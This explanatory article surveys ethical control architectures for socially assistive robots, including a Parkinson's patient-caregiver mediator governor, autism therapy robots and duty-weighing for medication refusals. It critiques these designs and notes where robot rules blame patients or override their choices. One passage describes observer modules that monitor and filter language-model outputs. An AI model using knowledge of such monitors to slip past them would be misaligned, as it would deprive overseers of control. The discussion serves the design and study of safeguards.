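# Ethical control architectures for socially assistive and therapeutic robots

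## Socially assistive robots and the ethical layer in their control systems

A socially assistive robot helps people mainly through social interaction (talk, gesture, coaching, company) rather than physical work. It may remind someone to take medicine, coach exercises after a stroke or play a turn-taking game with a child. When a clinician uses it to pursue a treatment goal, it is also a therapeutic robot. Some of these robots have an ethical control architecture, a control system with an identifiable part that checks, ranks, changes or blocks actions on ethical grounds. That part can be a list of rules, a calculation, a simulation, a second program that monitors a language model, or a person who can veto actions.

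*Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (Feil-Seifer and Matarić, 2005) defined the field as the overlap between assistive robotics and socially interactive robotics. Assistive robotics had mostly meant machines that touch or carry people, such as wheelchairs, manipulator arms and devices that move a patient's limbs. Socially interactive robotics studied interaction for its own sake. A socially assistive robot interacts with someone in order to give assistance and achieve measurable progress in recovery, rehabilitation or learning. One of the paper's examples was a stroke therapy in which the therapist reminds and coaches patients to keep using the weak arm without touching it, so a robot that only talks could do part of the job.

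Sandra Cota, a 79-year-old in the Bronx, has a companion robot called ElliQ, one of more than 900 that New York State's Office for the Aging has given to older people for free. Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a desktop device, more like a lamp than a person, with a metallic head that turns and lights up. ElliQ wishes its owner good morning, asks how she slept and remembers her answers, so if she mentions a sore back, it asks about it later. It also reminds people to take their medicine, and its makers describe its personality as that of a "caring granddaughter", according to i24NEWS's *AI companion robot offers new approach to rising global loneliness*. Users in the New York programme interact with it 41 times a day on average, and 88 percent of them report a positive change in their daily lives. These figures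 are users' own reports, and they are better evidence of heavy use than of benefit.

The second robot mediates between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can take away control of the facial muscles, so that patients look blank whatever they feel and caregivers misread them. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) presents a design for a robot that steps in when either person's dignity is threatened.

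The third is a training partner for an autistic child. *A platform-independent robot control architecture for multiple therapeutic scenarios* (Cao, Gómez Esteban and colleagues, 2016), from the European project DREAM, describes a plan for two social robots, Nao and Probo, to practise imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person) with children while a therapist supervises.

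### The control loop

However different they look, all three robots run the same basic loop:

1. Sense: microphones, cameras and other sensors collect data.
2. Estimate the situation: software turns the data into something usable, such as "the child has looked away" or "the patient has been silent for a minute".
3. Choose: the robot selects an action.
4. Act: the robot speaks, moves or waits. The person reacts, and the sensors pick up the reaction.

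Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, write the loop as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \xi_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ (the conversation so far and whatever else bears on what happens next), $a_t$ is the robot's action, and $\xi_t$ covers what the robot does not control, above all the user's own behaviour. The robot never has $s_t$ itself. It has an estimate, call it $\hat{s}_t$, and the quality of that estimate will matter a great deal below.

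The base controller proposes actions to achieve the task, before any ethical check. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, describes most robot controllers as a stack of three layers. The top layer sets a goal (fetch a beer from the fridge), the middle layer breaks it into tasks (go to the fridge, open the door), and the bottom layer turns each task into motor actions (move forward, raise the arm). An ethical module needs input at a level where ethical differences are visible. Raising an arm, for example, can't be judged ethically without knowing whether the robot is waving or blocking a doorway. Bremner and colleagues put their ethical layer between tasks and motor actions because their rules fitted that level best.

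### Four places for an ethical module

An ethical module can sit before the choice and work directly on $\hat{s}_t$, as Shim and Arkin's mediator does. The software turns sensor data into statements about the situation, compares them with if-then rules, and has the robot intervene between the two people only when a rule fires. A module in this position can start an action as well as prevent one, but it reacts only to situations that somebody has written a rule for.

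Engineers can also place the ethical module after the base controller's choice, as a filter. The controller proposes $a_t$, and the filter passes it if it is admissible, meaning that the ethical module allows it in the current situation. Otherwise, the filter blocks or changes it. In the design by Cao and colleagues, a self-monitoring module applies technical and ethical rules to the robot's behaviours before the motion system turns them into movement. Ramnauth and colleagues use a similar arrangement for language models, in which a separate observer checks each candidate output against stated constraints and can then filter it, have the model generate another, or redirect the conversation. Bremner and colleagues point out that a pure filter can evaluate only what the base controller proposes, so it cannot approve a call for help that the controller never proposes.

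A simulator beside the controller, called a consequence engine, makes up for part of this. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) lists its components as a model of the world around the robot, a model of the robot itself, and an exact copy of the robot's controller. Before the robot moves, the engine predicts and scores the state that would result from each candidate action $a_i$. In the experiment that *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) summarises, the robot invoked its engine every few seconds and used it to veto plans. Bremner and colleagues added a planner, which generates new tasks when every proposal from the base controller leads to an ethical problem. Their simulated human walks in a straight line towards an object. This is a workable model of someone crossing a room, but nobody has an equally simple model of how a lonely person will react to a remark.

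The remaining option is to let a therapist approve or override each action the robot proposes before the robot carries it out. A system can combine these options freely. Cao and colleagues use both the rule-based filter and a therapist, who selects the scenario, watches the robot's behaviour on a screen and can interrupt it.

Rules, filters and simulators all depend on the state estimate $\hat{s}_t$. If the software reads a distressed patient's blank face as calm, even a well-designed rule about distress will not trigger, and an accurate simulator will start from the wrong state. A therapist in the room can look at the patient and correct the estimate. This is probably the best technical reason for keeping a human in the loop, apart from questions of responsibility.

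### Levels of autonomy

Robots also differ in how much of the control loop they run themselves. In Wizard of Oz control, a hidden person operates the robot remotely while the user believes that it acts by itself. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) called this the typical approach in robot-assisted therapy. In supervised autonomy, the robot proposes its own actions, and a therapist can override each one before the robot carries it out. In full autonomy, the robot runs the whole loop without anyone approving individual actions.

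The literature uses the term "supervised autonomy" more loosely. *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016), another DREAM paper, uses it to mean that the operator gives the robot goals and the robot works towards them by itself. The robot can therefore take more actions without approval than it could if the operator had a veto over each step.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Experiments in Socially Assistive Robotics* (2017) treats autonomy as a spectrum and sorts experiments into autonomous, mixed and manual. Its reviewers asked four questions about each experiment and found the one about how the robot was controlled the hardest to answer. A later review, *Affective Robotics For Wellbeing* (2023), covered studies from January 2013 to May 2022 and counted six with a Wizard of Oz set-up, nine with a semi-autonomous robot and nine with a fully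 autonomous one. In one of the nine semi-autonomous studies, the robot ran the task by itself while a researcher steered it around a care centre, so the label does not imply that a therapist could veto the robot's actions.

A robot's level of autonomy determines what an experiment can show about its ethical module. Under Wizard of Oz control, a human operator makes the ethical judgements, so if the robot behaves well for ten sessions, the result shows little about what software would have done. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) reports that most robot therapies for the mental health of neurodivergent children still rely on this arrangement, and calls it unsustainable because of the cost and time involved. Removing the operator saves that money but also removes the person who was making the ethical judgements.

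### Physical safety, ethical acceptability and vulnerable users

One reason Feil-Seifer and Matarić gave for working on robots that never touch people is that these robots pose a much lower safety risk. The lower risk makes them easier to test and deploy. But a robot can do wrong without physically harming anyone.

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulate a robot that reminds a care resident to take her medicine. She acknowledges the reminder, and the robot then detects that she has not taken the tablet. It can report her to a care worker at once, log the missed dose and wait for the next one, or remind her again. Suppose that missing this particular dose does no damage, that she has decided to skip it, and that the robot reports her anyway. Nobody has touched her and her health is no worse. The robot has nonetheless gone over her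 head in a matter that was hers to decide, and she may well trust it less afterwards. A safety check on speed, force and distance would pass all three options, so it cannot separate the acceptable ones from the rest. (With a medicine that she cannot do without, staying silent might be the wrong choice, and the same check would miss that too.)

Bremner and colleagues call safe behaviour essential but not sufficient, and say that other things are also at stake in homes and healthcare, including free will, privacy and dignity. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) say that robots should be "more than safe" and arguably explicitly ethical, meaning that they represent ethical considerations and use them to choose actions. Other researchers dispute that robots should be explicitly ethical.

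With most products, the last safeguard is the customer, who can complain, switch the product off or send it back. The robot ElliQ, for example, has a physical mute button. But an objection helps only if the person notices that something is wrong and says so or acts on it, and the robot or a human then registers the objection and responds.

A vulnerable user is a person who is less able to judge, refuse or correct what the robot does because of age, illness, disability or dependence. *Beyond the Metal Flesh* (Boch, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts patients with physical, cognitive or emotional impairments as vulnerable. Socially assistive robots already work in dementia care, where a patient may not remember what she agreed to last week. A child in hospital may feel uncomfortable and be unable to communicate it, a problem that *Application of Social Robots in Healthcare* (Ragno, Borboni and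 colleagues, 2023) raises in connection with robots that calm children before surgery. *Towards a Robot Computational Model to Preserve Dignity in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2015) describes Parkinson's patients who cannot show their feelings nonverbally. Someone who depends on the robot for most of her company is able to object, but may tolerate a lot before she does.

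Vulnerability depends on the person and the action, not on age alone. A mentally sharp 79-year-old can easily turn down a robot's offer of a crossword, but it is less clear whether she can judge what a conversational robot should remember about her health and who should see that information.

The weak safeguard and the weak estimate also tend to fail together, because the blank face that hides a patient's displeasure from his caregiver also hides it from the robot's camera. A designer who treats a lack of protest as agreement will be wrong most often about the people the robot was built for.

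### From machine ethics to language-model robots

Research on care robots and research on machine ethics developed separately. By the early 2000s the Pearl project had a robot helping older people plan and keep their schedules, and other groups were trying mobile robots with autistic children. Ragno and colleagues find that the number of publications on social robots for healthcare has grown continuously since at least 2003. Over the same decade, philosophers and computer scientists asked how to build an artificial moral agent, a machine that takes moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. They debated whether designers should write the ethics into the control system (top-down) or have the machine learn acceptable behaviour (bottom-up).

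One of the first ethical control designs to reach care robots came from military research. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had worked on an ethical governor that checked an armed robot's lethal actions against international humanitarian law. In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators* (2014), Arkin proposed reusing that architecture in a robot that mediates between patients and caregivers. The military governor's only possible output was permission to fire, but the mediator has to produce a suitable intervention.

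The first consequence engine from Alan Winfield's group in Bristol also dates from 2014. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that it ran on small e-puck robots and evaluated every possible action on a grid. A 2016 version on Nao robots evaluated only a sample of the possible actions. The DREAM project was building its supervised therapy robots in the same years. *DREAM Lite* (2021) describes how the project's decision software learned from the psychologist's corrections to its interpretations of the child during a session.

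All of these designs assumed a base controller with a fairly short list of possible actions. A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce fluent language, can propose almost any sentence. Its behaviour comes from statistical patterns rather than explicit rules, so a designer cannot check every option in advance. Ramnauth and colleagues, who have applied their observer to small talk, autism therapy at home and the calming of conflicts in schools, add that harm in these settings often builds up gradually. Each reply is acceptable on its own, but the conversation drifts into advice that the robot should not give or reassurance that does not fit. They therefore apply constraints to the whole interaction as well as to single replies. They do not claim an absolute guarantee, because the estimate of the situation remains uncertain and social norms are hard to turn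 into criteria that a program can check.

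## Rule-based governors and the Parkinson's disease mediator

Arkin's military governor sat between the software that chose an armed robot's actions and the low-level controllers that moved its parts. It set a variable called permission-to-fire to true only if a proposed lethal action satisfied constraints drawn from the laws of war. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes a version that also assesses proportionality, meaning whether the harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. Researchers usually credit this governor as the first implemented system to reason explicitly about ethics.

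Arkin and his co-authors argued that eldercare robots and robot nannies need moral limits too. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that the whole point of the architecture was to make it general. His group chose early-stage Parkinson's disease for the move into healthcare.

### Facial masking

Parkinson's disease slows and stiffens movement, including in the face, where it causes a blank expression known as facial masking. In *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen explain how masking damages the bond between patient and caregiver. Slack lips and an unbroken stare make a patient look cold, apathetic or incompetent. She can describe her feelings accurately, but listeners often ignore her words because her face doesn't match them. Even a genuine smile can look false because the muscles that crinkle the eyes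 barely move.

Caregivers then become overconfident in their first impression and notice mainly what confirms it. The impression can also be self-fulfilling, because a practitioner who thinks a masked patient is withdrawn may ask her different questions and get withdrawn answers. In one experiment that the three researchers cite, interviewers drew more positive communication from Parkinson's patients by asking what had been satisfying in the past week than by asking what had been difficult. Pettinati and Arkin note in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (2018) that even experienced caregivers see masked patients as more depressed and less mentally capable than patients without masking.

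So the original mistake is mostly the caregiver's. The rules that Shim and Arkin wrote mostly concern the patient.

### From permission to intervention

For the mediator, Shim and Arkin replaced the military constraints with if-then rules. They added a response output field to each rule to link it to an intervention, such as a spoken line with a gesture.

The intervening governor checks what two people are doing, whereas the military governor checks the robot's own proposed action. The robot's action is the intervening governor's output, and the main safeguard on it is that the designers chose in advance what the robot can say. If the military governor wrongly refuses an action, the robot holds its fire, which is usually the safer mistake, but a mediator that wrongly intervenes interrupts two people who were getting along.

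The software works through these steps:

1. Microphones, cameras and a pressure sensor in the patient's chair collect data. The system also takes in the patient's medical history and the doctor's instructions, and encodes them as a list of risks specific to that patient.
2. An evidence generator turns the data into logical assertions, which are statements that are either true or false. There are twelve of these, for example "the patient is not detected in the seat".
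3. The evidence generator writes the assertions to an evidence blackboard, a shared memory that the rule software can read.
4. The rule interpreter compares the blackboard with the "if" part of each active rule. If the condition holds, the rule fires and produces its response output.
5. When several rules fire, the software ranks them in an order that experts have set beforehand, with safety at the top. It breaks ties at random.
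6. The intervention generator looks up the set of actions for each output (there are sets for anger, quietness, leaving and danger). It picks one spoken line and one gesture, at random if there are several.

The robot speaks only one line at a time, from the highest-ranked set, but it can add gestures from the other sets if they don't need the same motors. If a patient is swearing and the software also detects a danger, the robot gives the safety warning and doesn't respond to the swearing, except perhaps with a calming gesture.

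A short-term history records the interventions the robot has already tried. If the same violation keeps recurring after an intervention, the software treats that intervention as ineffective and doesn't repeat it. This keeps the robot from nagging. But taken literally, the rule would also soon leave the robot with nothing to say about a persistent danger, because the safety set contains only one line.

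The main advantage of this design is that people can read it. Every rule records its formal condition, its clinical source and whether it is active. If a patient asks why the robot interrupted her, a clinician can find the rule that fired and, if it was a bad one, switch it off without retraining anything. Some designs from 2026 are neuro-symbolic, which means they combine learned models with explicit rules like these. One of them, GRACE, is a governor for language-model systems.

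### The six rules

Shim and Arkin class staying seated and safety as obligations and the other four as prohibitions.

| Rule | The robot intervenes when | What the robot may say |
|---|---|---|
| Yelling | the patient's voice stays far above its usual level for too long | "Let's calm down now." |
| Foul language | the patient's foul utterances pass a set number | the same lines as for yelling |
| Interrupting | the patient talks over the caregiver, and it isn't just a listening signal such as "uh-huh" | the same lines as for yelling |
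| Withdrawal | the patient's microphone picks up too little sound for too long | a question about whether she feels bad, a request to answer, or a joke |
| Staying seated | the chair sensor detects nobody for too long | a request to come back and continue the session |
| Safety | the patient or the caregiver is in a situation that the system has listed as a risk | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." |

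People differ in how loudly they talk, so the yelling rule starts from a personal baseline. In the first few minutes of the session, the system measures the average volume of the patient's voice in decibels, $\alpha$. If $v(u)$ is the volume at time $u$, the rule fires at time $t$ when

$$v(u) > \alpha + \tau_{\text{voiceDB}} \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in } [\,t - \tau_{\text{yellingTime}},\ t\,]$$

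The threshold $\tau_{\text{voiceDB}}$ sets how much louder than normal the voice has to be, and $\tau_{\text{yellingTime}}$ sets how long it has to stay that loud. Shim and Arkin planned to find both values by experiment. In an example with invented numbers, if the baseline is 60 decibels, the margin 12 decibels and the duration five seconds, then six seconds at 75 decibels triggers the rule, but a two-second shout at 80 decibels does not.

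The baseline stops the robot from scolding someone who is naturally loud, but it only works if the patient speaks typically in the first few minutes. A patient who starts out tense and mumbling gets a low $\alpha$ and may cross the threshold later just by relaxing and speaking up, while one who arrives angry gets a high $\alpha$ and can keep shouting without crossing it.

### Artificial moral emotions

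The governor is for extreme situations. For everyday misunderstandings, the project used a second module, the ethical adaptor, which represents moral emotions as numbers and uses them to influence what the robot does. In the military architecture, the only such emotion was guilt, which restricted the robot's options. Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen adapted the same psychological model to empathy:

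$$\text{Empathy}_{i,j} = a_j(\beta_j - \theta_i), \qquad \beta_j = \sum_k \sigma_k \beta_{j,k} + \tau$$

Here $\beta_{j,k}$ is how strongly component $k$ of situation $j$ tends to produce the emotion, $\sigma_k$ is the weight of that component, and $\tau$ adjusts for user input. The threshold $\theta_i$ is how much it takes before robot $i$ registers any empathy, and $a_j$, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the situation needs an empathic response. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a patient drops her pills and apologises, and that the components add up to $\beta_j = 0.8$. With $\theta_i = 0.3$ and $a_j = 0.5$, the robot's empathy level is 0.25. This level controls how strongly the robot expresses empathy, and the formula does not require the robot to feel anything.

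Pettinati and Arkin (2015) applied this approach to the patient and caregiver. Their model estimates the patient's shame and the caregiver's empathy at moments in the conversation that call for empathy. A large gap between the two levels indicates that the patient's dignity is at risk, and the robot responds mainly with posture and movement. Arkin described the aim as congruence, meaning that each person accurately understands what the other is experiencing, and did not expect the robot to fix the relationship.

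This suits the problem of masking much better than a rule about yelling, but it is also much harder to do, because a masked face doesn't show shame. Arkin planned to use heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance, as well as a paddle that the user moves by hand. A racing heart could be a sign of shame, but it could also come from excitement or climbing stairs. The paddle is more promising because it lets the patient decide what to signal. A robot that detects shame from her body and displays it to her caregiver might reveal something she wanted to keep to herself.

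### The interviews of 2017

Shim and Arkin first had an occupational therapy expert on Parkinson's disease review the rules. The expert wanted them to put safety before everything else, make more use of the patient's medical history, and avoid interventions that blamed the patient. They revised the design accordingly. They next planned to hold focus groups of patients and caregivers, who would watch videos of the robot during a task such as sorting the week's medicines.

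Shim and Arkin, now with Michael Pettinati, presented a working version at a robotics conference in 2017. According to Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, they installed the governor on a humanoid robot and filmed several staged situations that called for an intervention. They showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and interviewed them about what the robot did and whether it was appropriate. Torres (2017) reports that there were nine participants in *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?*.

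In Torres's first example, a patient gets loudly frustrated with a pill bottle and the robot says "I understand. Let's calm down a little bit!" In the second, a patient walks out and the robot waves its hands and asks her to return. The participants liked the safety rule but disliked the robot's commanding and critical tone. One, imagining being told to calm down, said "I'd smack him." Participants also worried about privacy and asked whether both people would have consented to a robot mediator. None of them wanted it to have the authority to judge patients or make them feel blamed.

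We can't tell from nine people over 60 watching videos how patients with Parkinson's disease would react during a real session. The study is still useful for finding objections. The expert had raised the one about blame two years earlier, and Shim and Arkin had revised the interventions in response. If viewers still heard blame after that, the wording probably isn't the only problem. The anger rules are written for a patient who is misbehaving. Shim and Arkin took them partly from a manual for outpatient treatment of substance abuse, under which therapists identify the unacceptable behaviour and state the consequences if it continues. That is a strange model for treating someone who can't open a pill bottle because of a movement disorder.

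The team used the interviews to gather suggestions for changing the rules and the robot's behaviour before further trials. One option would be for the robot to say less. Pettinati and Arkin later described a robotic lamp that Hoffman and colleagues had tested, which shivered when arguing couples raised their voices. It seemed to break the tension for some couples without distracting them. The lamp responded to loudness, much like the yelling rule, but it didn't tell anyone to calm down.

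### Whose behaviour the rules restrict

Five of the six rules apply only to the patient, although Shim and Arkin's stated aim is the dignity of both people. Of the twelve assertions on the blackboard, eleven describe the patient and one records whether the caregiver is at risk. Under these rules, the robot does not respond if a caregiver shouts, swears or talks over the patient. Torres says the 2017 version tracks both people's voices and locations, but in both of her examples the patient triggers the robot's response.

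Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen had suggested several ways a robot could respond to caregivers' mistakes. It could remind a practitioner to consider other explanations for a blank face, tell him how accurately he was reading the patient, or prompt him to ask better questions. The six rules include none of these. Shim and Arkin explain that they chose rules that cover a broad range of cases and that a robot can detect systematically, and shouting is certainly easier to detect than a wrong impression. What the sensors could measure therefore partly determined whose behaviour the robot would correct.

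The 2018 model by Pettinati and Arkin largely corrects this. It treats the caregiver as the more powerful person in the relationship and defines six problem states. In one, the caregiver is inattentive or aggressive, and the robot responds by encouraging empathy. The model draws on transformative mediation, in which a mediator helps both people express themselves and hear each other without pushing them to agree. The mediator often amplifies the emotion in a conversation so that the other person notices it, whereas "Let's calm down now" is meant to reduce it.

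Shim and Arkin describe the rule about staying seated as the patient's obligation to remain until the session ends, but a competent adult is normally free to walk out of therapy. Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen count encroachments on autonomy as a threat to dignity, along with loss of privacy, strong or continued pain, and damage to self-respect and personal identity. By that definition, a robot that calls a patient back to her chair may threaten the dignity it was built to protect. If she left because she was in pain, calling her back may also threaten her dignity by prolonging that pain.

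In the rule's defence, the robot only asks and can't hold anyone. A human therapist would probably also say something if a patient got up halfway through. The chair sensor also waits a while, so that someone shifting position doesn't set it off. A better rule would have the robot ask whether the patient is all right, let the caregiver know, and accept a "no". If leaving is dangerous, for example because the patient is likely to fall, the safety rule already covers it.

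A fixed order of priority can put safety first, but it provides no way to weigh amounts of safety against amounts of freedom. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) addresses the related problem of what a robot should do when ethical frameworks recommend different actions.

The withdrawal rule treats silence as a sign that the patient doesn't want to take part, but silence in Parkinson's disease can have other causes. Patients often have trouble articulating words, and a microphone with a minimum volume threshold may register weak speech as silence. A patient may also be content to listen, or may have gone quiet because of the questions she is being asked.

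Pettinati and Arkin (2019) describe a case where the rule would do harm. A patient sits quietly while her caregiver says that she seems depressed and wonders whether she needs more help. She actually feels good about her independence, but she doesn't want to contradict the person she relies on. Under the withdrawal rule, the robot might ask her whether she feels bad, which would reinforce the caregiver's mistake.

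### How often the robot would be wrong

A false intervention is an intervention by the robot when nothing was wrong. Even a fairly accurate detector produces a lot of them if real violations are rare. As an illustration, divide an hour of conversation into 60 one-minute windows and suppose that 1% of them contain a violation. The governor detects 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent in 95% of the other windows (its specificity). Then the expected numbers per hour are

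$$\text{correct interventions} = 60 \times 0.01 \times 0.90 = 0.54$$

$$\text{false interventions} = 60 \times 0.99 \times 0.05 = 2.97$$

In two hours, the robot would intervene about seven times, and about six of those interventions (roughly 85%) would be mistakes, even though its accuracy figures seem respectable. Specificity would have to rise to about 99.1% for even half of the interventions to be correct. That figure applies to the whole governor, which runs six rules at once. If the rules make errors independently, each one needs a specificity of around 99.85%.

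Designers can reduce false interventions by raising the thresholds, but the robot will then miss more real violations. The best threshold probably differs for each rule, because an unnecessary safety warning is a small nuisance compared with a missed fall, while telling a patient to calm down without reason achieves nothing and may permanently put them off the robot.

In a 2019 study from the same project, Pettinati and Arkin recorded students arguing about a law that allowed people to carry concealed guns on campus. Each student argued with an actor they believed was another participant, and either the student or the actor had the more powerful role. The analysis covered 28 students, 14 in each role. Throughout, a robot sat nearby making small movements unrelated to the discussion. The students largely ignored it and didn't find it disruptive, so having a quiet robot present seems to have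 few drawbacks.

Afterwards, a program used sound from the student's microphone and video from a webcam to look for strained moments that human raters had marked. It found 38.5% of the moments when a less powerful student was withdrawn or hostile, and 42% of its flags for these moments were correct. It found only 21.1% of the moments when a more powerful student was inattentive or aggressive, though 51.6% of those flags were correct.

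These figures are worse than they look because the actor provoked conflict on purpose. For the average student, the raters saw weakness or alienation in nearly half of the segments. If the specific states the program was meant to detect were nearly that common, flagging segments at random would have worked about as well. A calm session of medicine sorting would have fewer problems to find, so an even smaller share of the program's flags would be correct. The raters agreed only moderately about which moments were strained, so part of the difficulty may be that there isn't a clear answer.

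Some of the errors bear directly on the six rules. Students spoke loudly because they were excited. The actor's voice leaked into the student's microphone, and the program took it for a quiet remark by the student. Pettinati and Arkin conclude that loudness alone isn't necessarily enough to identify a strained relationship. They recommend that the robot's early interventions be positive and assume nothing about how people feel, and that the robot wait for several detections before acting on a supposed emotion. The students also presumably had normally expressive faces, an advantage the program would lose with patients who have facial masking.

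### An autonomous robot for sorting medicines

In *Challenges in Designing a Fully Autonomous Socially Assistive Robot*, Wilson, Tickle-Degnen and Scheutz (2019) report that student volunteers can be misleading test users. They built a robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease sort pills into a grid, with a column for each day and a row for each time of day. One camera counts the pills of each colour in each cell, and another follows the user's gaze.

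Wilson and colleagues tried to respect the user's autonomy through the amount of help the robot gives, rather than by including an ethical governor among its seven software components. They took the idea from occupational therapists, who can use a scale of nine levels of assistance to match their help to what the client needs. A therapist who helps too much ends up making the client's decisions for her, while one who helps too little leaves her unable to carry out her own. The robot uses only the four lowest levels, which don't involve physical help. This approach avoids one weakness of the intervening governor, since the robot can respect the user's choices without first detecting a violation.

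The students rated the robot very positively, but most of the participants with Parkinson's disease rated it negatively, which surprised the researchers. Wilson and colleagues give three reasons. People had many different routines for sorting medicines at home, and the robot would have had to adapt to them. Patients had needs that the students didn't have. And the technologies people already knew affected how they judged a new one. The patients were also judging help with a task that mattered in their own lives. Wilson and colleagues conclude that researchers should involve the intended users as early as possible, and they doubt that fully autonomous assistive robots for older adults will be available soon.

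In *Are Robots Ready for Administering Health Status Surveys* (Briggs, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, 2015), people with Parkinson's disease reacted positively overall to a robot that interviewed them about their health. They preferred the human interviewer, but the robot did as well at maintaining their dignity. An interviewer mostly asks questions and listens, so it rarely needs to correct anyone, which may partly explain why the interviews went better than the medicine sorting.

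## Weighing duties and adjusting values in elder-care robots

When a competent adult refuses her medicine, a robot deciding whether to tell someone has to weigh concern for her health against respect for her choices. A fixed order of priority, like the one in the Parkinson's mediator, treats a skipped vitamin the same as a skipped heart drug, so the robot needs some measure of how much the refusal could harm her and how much reporting it would intrude on her autonomy.

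Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have worked on this problem since the early 2000s. They start from W. D. Ross's 1930 argument that ethics consists of several duties, each of which binds us unless another outweighs it. Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty takes precedence and trusted the judgement of thoughtful people. The Andersons try to derive a formula from such judgements. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they trace the method to John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which a philosopher generalises from intuitions about particular cases, tests the resulting principle on further cases, and repeats until principle and intuition agree.

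### The medication refusal in numbers

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson give each action a number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. For a robot that reminds patients to take medicine, their software and an ethicist arrived at three duties: minimise harm (scored from −1 to +1), maximise benefit (−2 to +2) and maximise respect for autonomy (−1 to +1).

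In the Andersons' example, a patient refuses her medicine and the robot can notify an overseer or not. Notifying scores +1 on preventing harm and −1 on autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 and +1. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, −2), so notifying is two points better on preventing harm and two points worse on autonomy. The Andersons consider preventing harm more important in this case, so the robot should notify the overseer.

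Write $\Delta$ for the difference between action $a_1$ and action $a_2$ on a duty. The principle that the software learned counts $a_1$ as preferable to $a_2$ if at least one of these conditions holds:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} \geq 1$$

$$\Delta_{\text{benefit}} \geq 3$$

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} \geq -1 \ \text{ and } \ \Delta_{\text{benefit}} \geq -3 \ \text{ and } \ \Delta_{\text{autonomy}} \geq -1$$

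A positive $\Delta_{\text{harm}}$ means that $a_1$ prevents harm better. The table applies the principle to three refusals, with scores in the order harm, benefit, autonomy. The first row uses the published values, with benefit set to zero, and the other two use illustrative values on the same scale.

| If the patient misses the dose | Notify | Don't notify | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
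| she comes to harm | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −2) | notify (first condition) |
| she is a little less comfortable | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | don't notify |
| she loses a large benefit | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) | notify (second condition) |

In the middle row, notifying fails all three conditions. It fails the third because it scores two points lower on autonomy than not notifying. Swapping the two actions reverses the signs to (0, −2, 2), which passes the third condition, so not notifying is preferable and the robot leaves her alone.

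The first two conditions don't mention autonomy, so the patient's right to refuse decides the matter only when little harm or benefit is at stake. That is a substantial moral position, and a nurse reading the three lines might not notice it.

An obvious objection to any such scheme is that it puts unlike things on a single scale. The Andersons partly avoid this because the robot never adds the scores into a total, so nobody has to say how many units of comfort equal one unit of freedom. They say they proved in 2006 that fixed weights for each duty cannot capture how the duties interact, which is one reason they use conditions instead. But the thresholds still trade benefit against autonomy. A benefit difference of 4 overrides any loss of autonomy and a difference of 2 does not, and someone had to judge the cases that set the threshold between them.

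### How the software learns a principle

The learning program is GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, call a general ethical dilemma analyser. It uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It works like this:

1. An ethicist enters a case, saying which features matter, how strongly each is present, and which of the two actions is right.
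2. GenEth stores the difference in scores as a positive example, and the same difference with its signs reversed as a negative example.
3. It starts with thresholds so low that every example passes, then raises them until no negative example does.
4. If this also shuts out a positive example, GenEth adds an alternative set of thresholds, joined to the first by "or", to let that example back in.

The paper's worked example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should leave him in control. From this case, GenEth learns only that the preferable action must not be much worse for the driver's autonomy. In the second case, he drifts in and out of his lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. Taking over reduces his autonomy, so the first rule no longer covers every positive example. GenEth therefore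 adds an alternative rule that an action is also preferable if it is better at keeping the car in its lane.

GenEth also catches contradictions. If an ethicist gives two cases identical scores but opposite verdicts, either a verdict is wrong or the scores omit something relevant. The ethicist must then name another relevant feature or use a wider range of scores. This check may be the most useful part of the method, even for people who never put the principle into a robot, because it makes them explain why two similar patients should be treated differently.

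Training on only a few cases leaves gaps, which is a weakness. GenEth stops raising a threshold once it has excluded the negative examples, so the medication principle can contain a −1 where a reader might expect a 0. Suppose notifying scores +1 on harm, not notifying scores 0, and the other scores match the first row of the table. The difference is (1, 0, −2), so notifying passes the first condition. But the reverse, (−1, 0, 2), passes the third. Each action then counts as preferable to the other, so GenEth treats them as tied and the robot may do either. A nurse would probably want a definite answer when the harm is moderate. Another training case might well close this gap, but someone would have to find that case first.

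### When the robot reminds, waits or notifies

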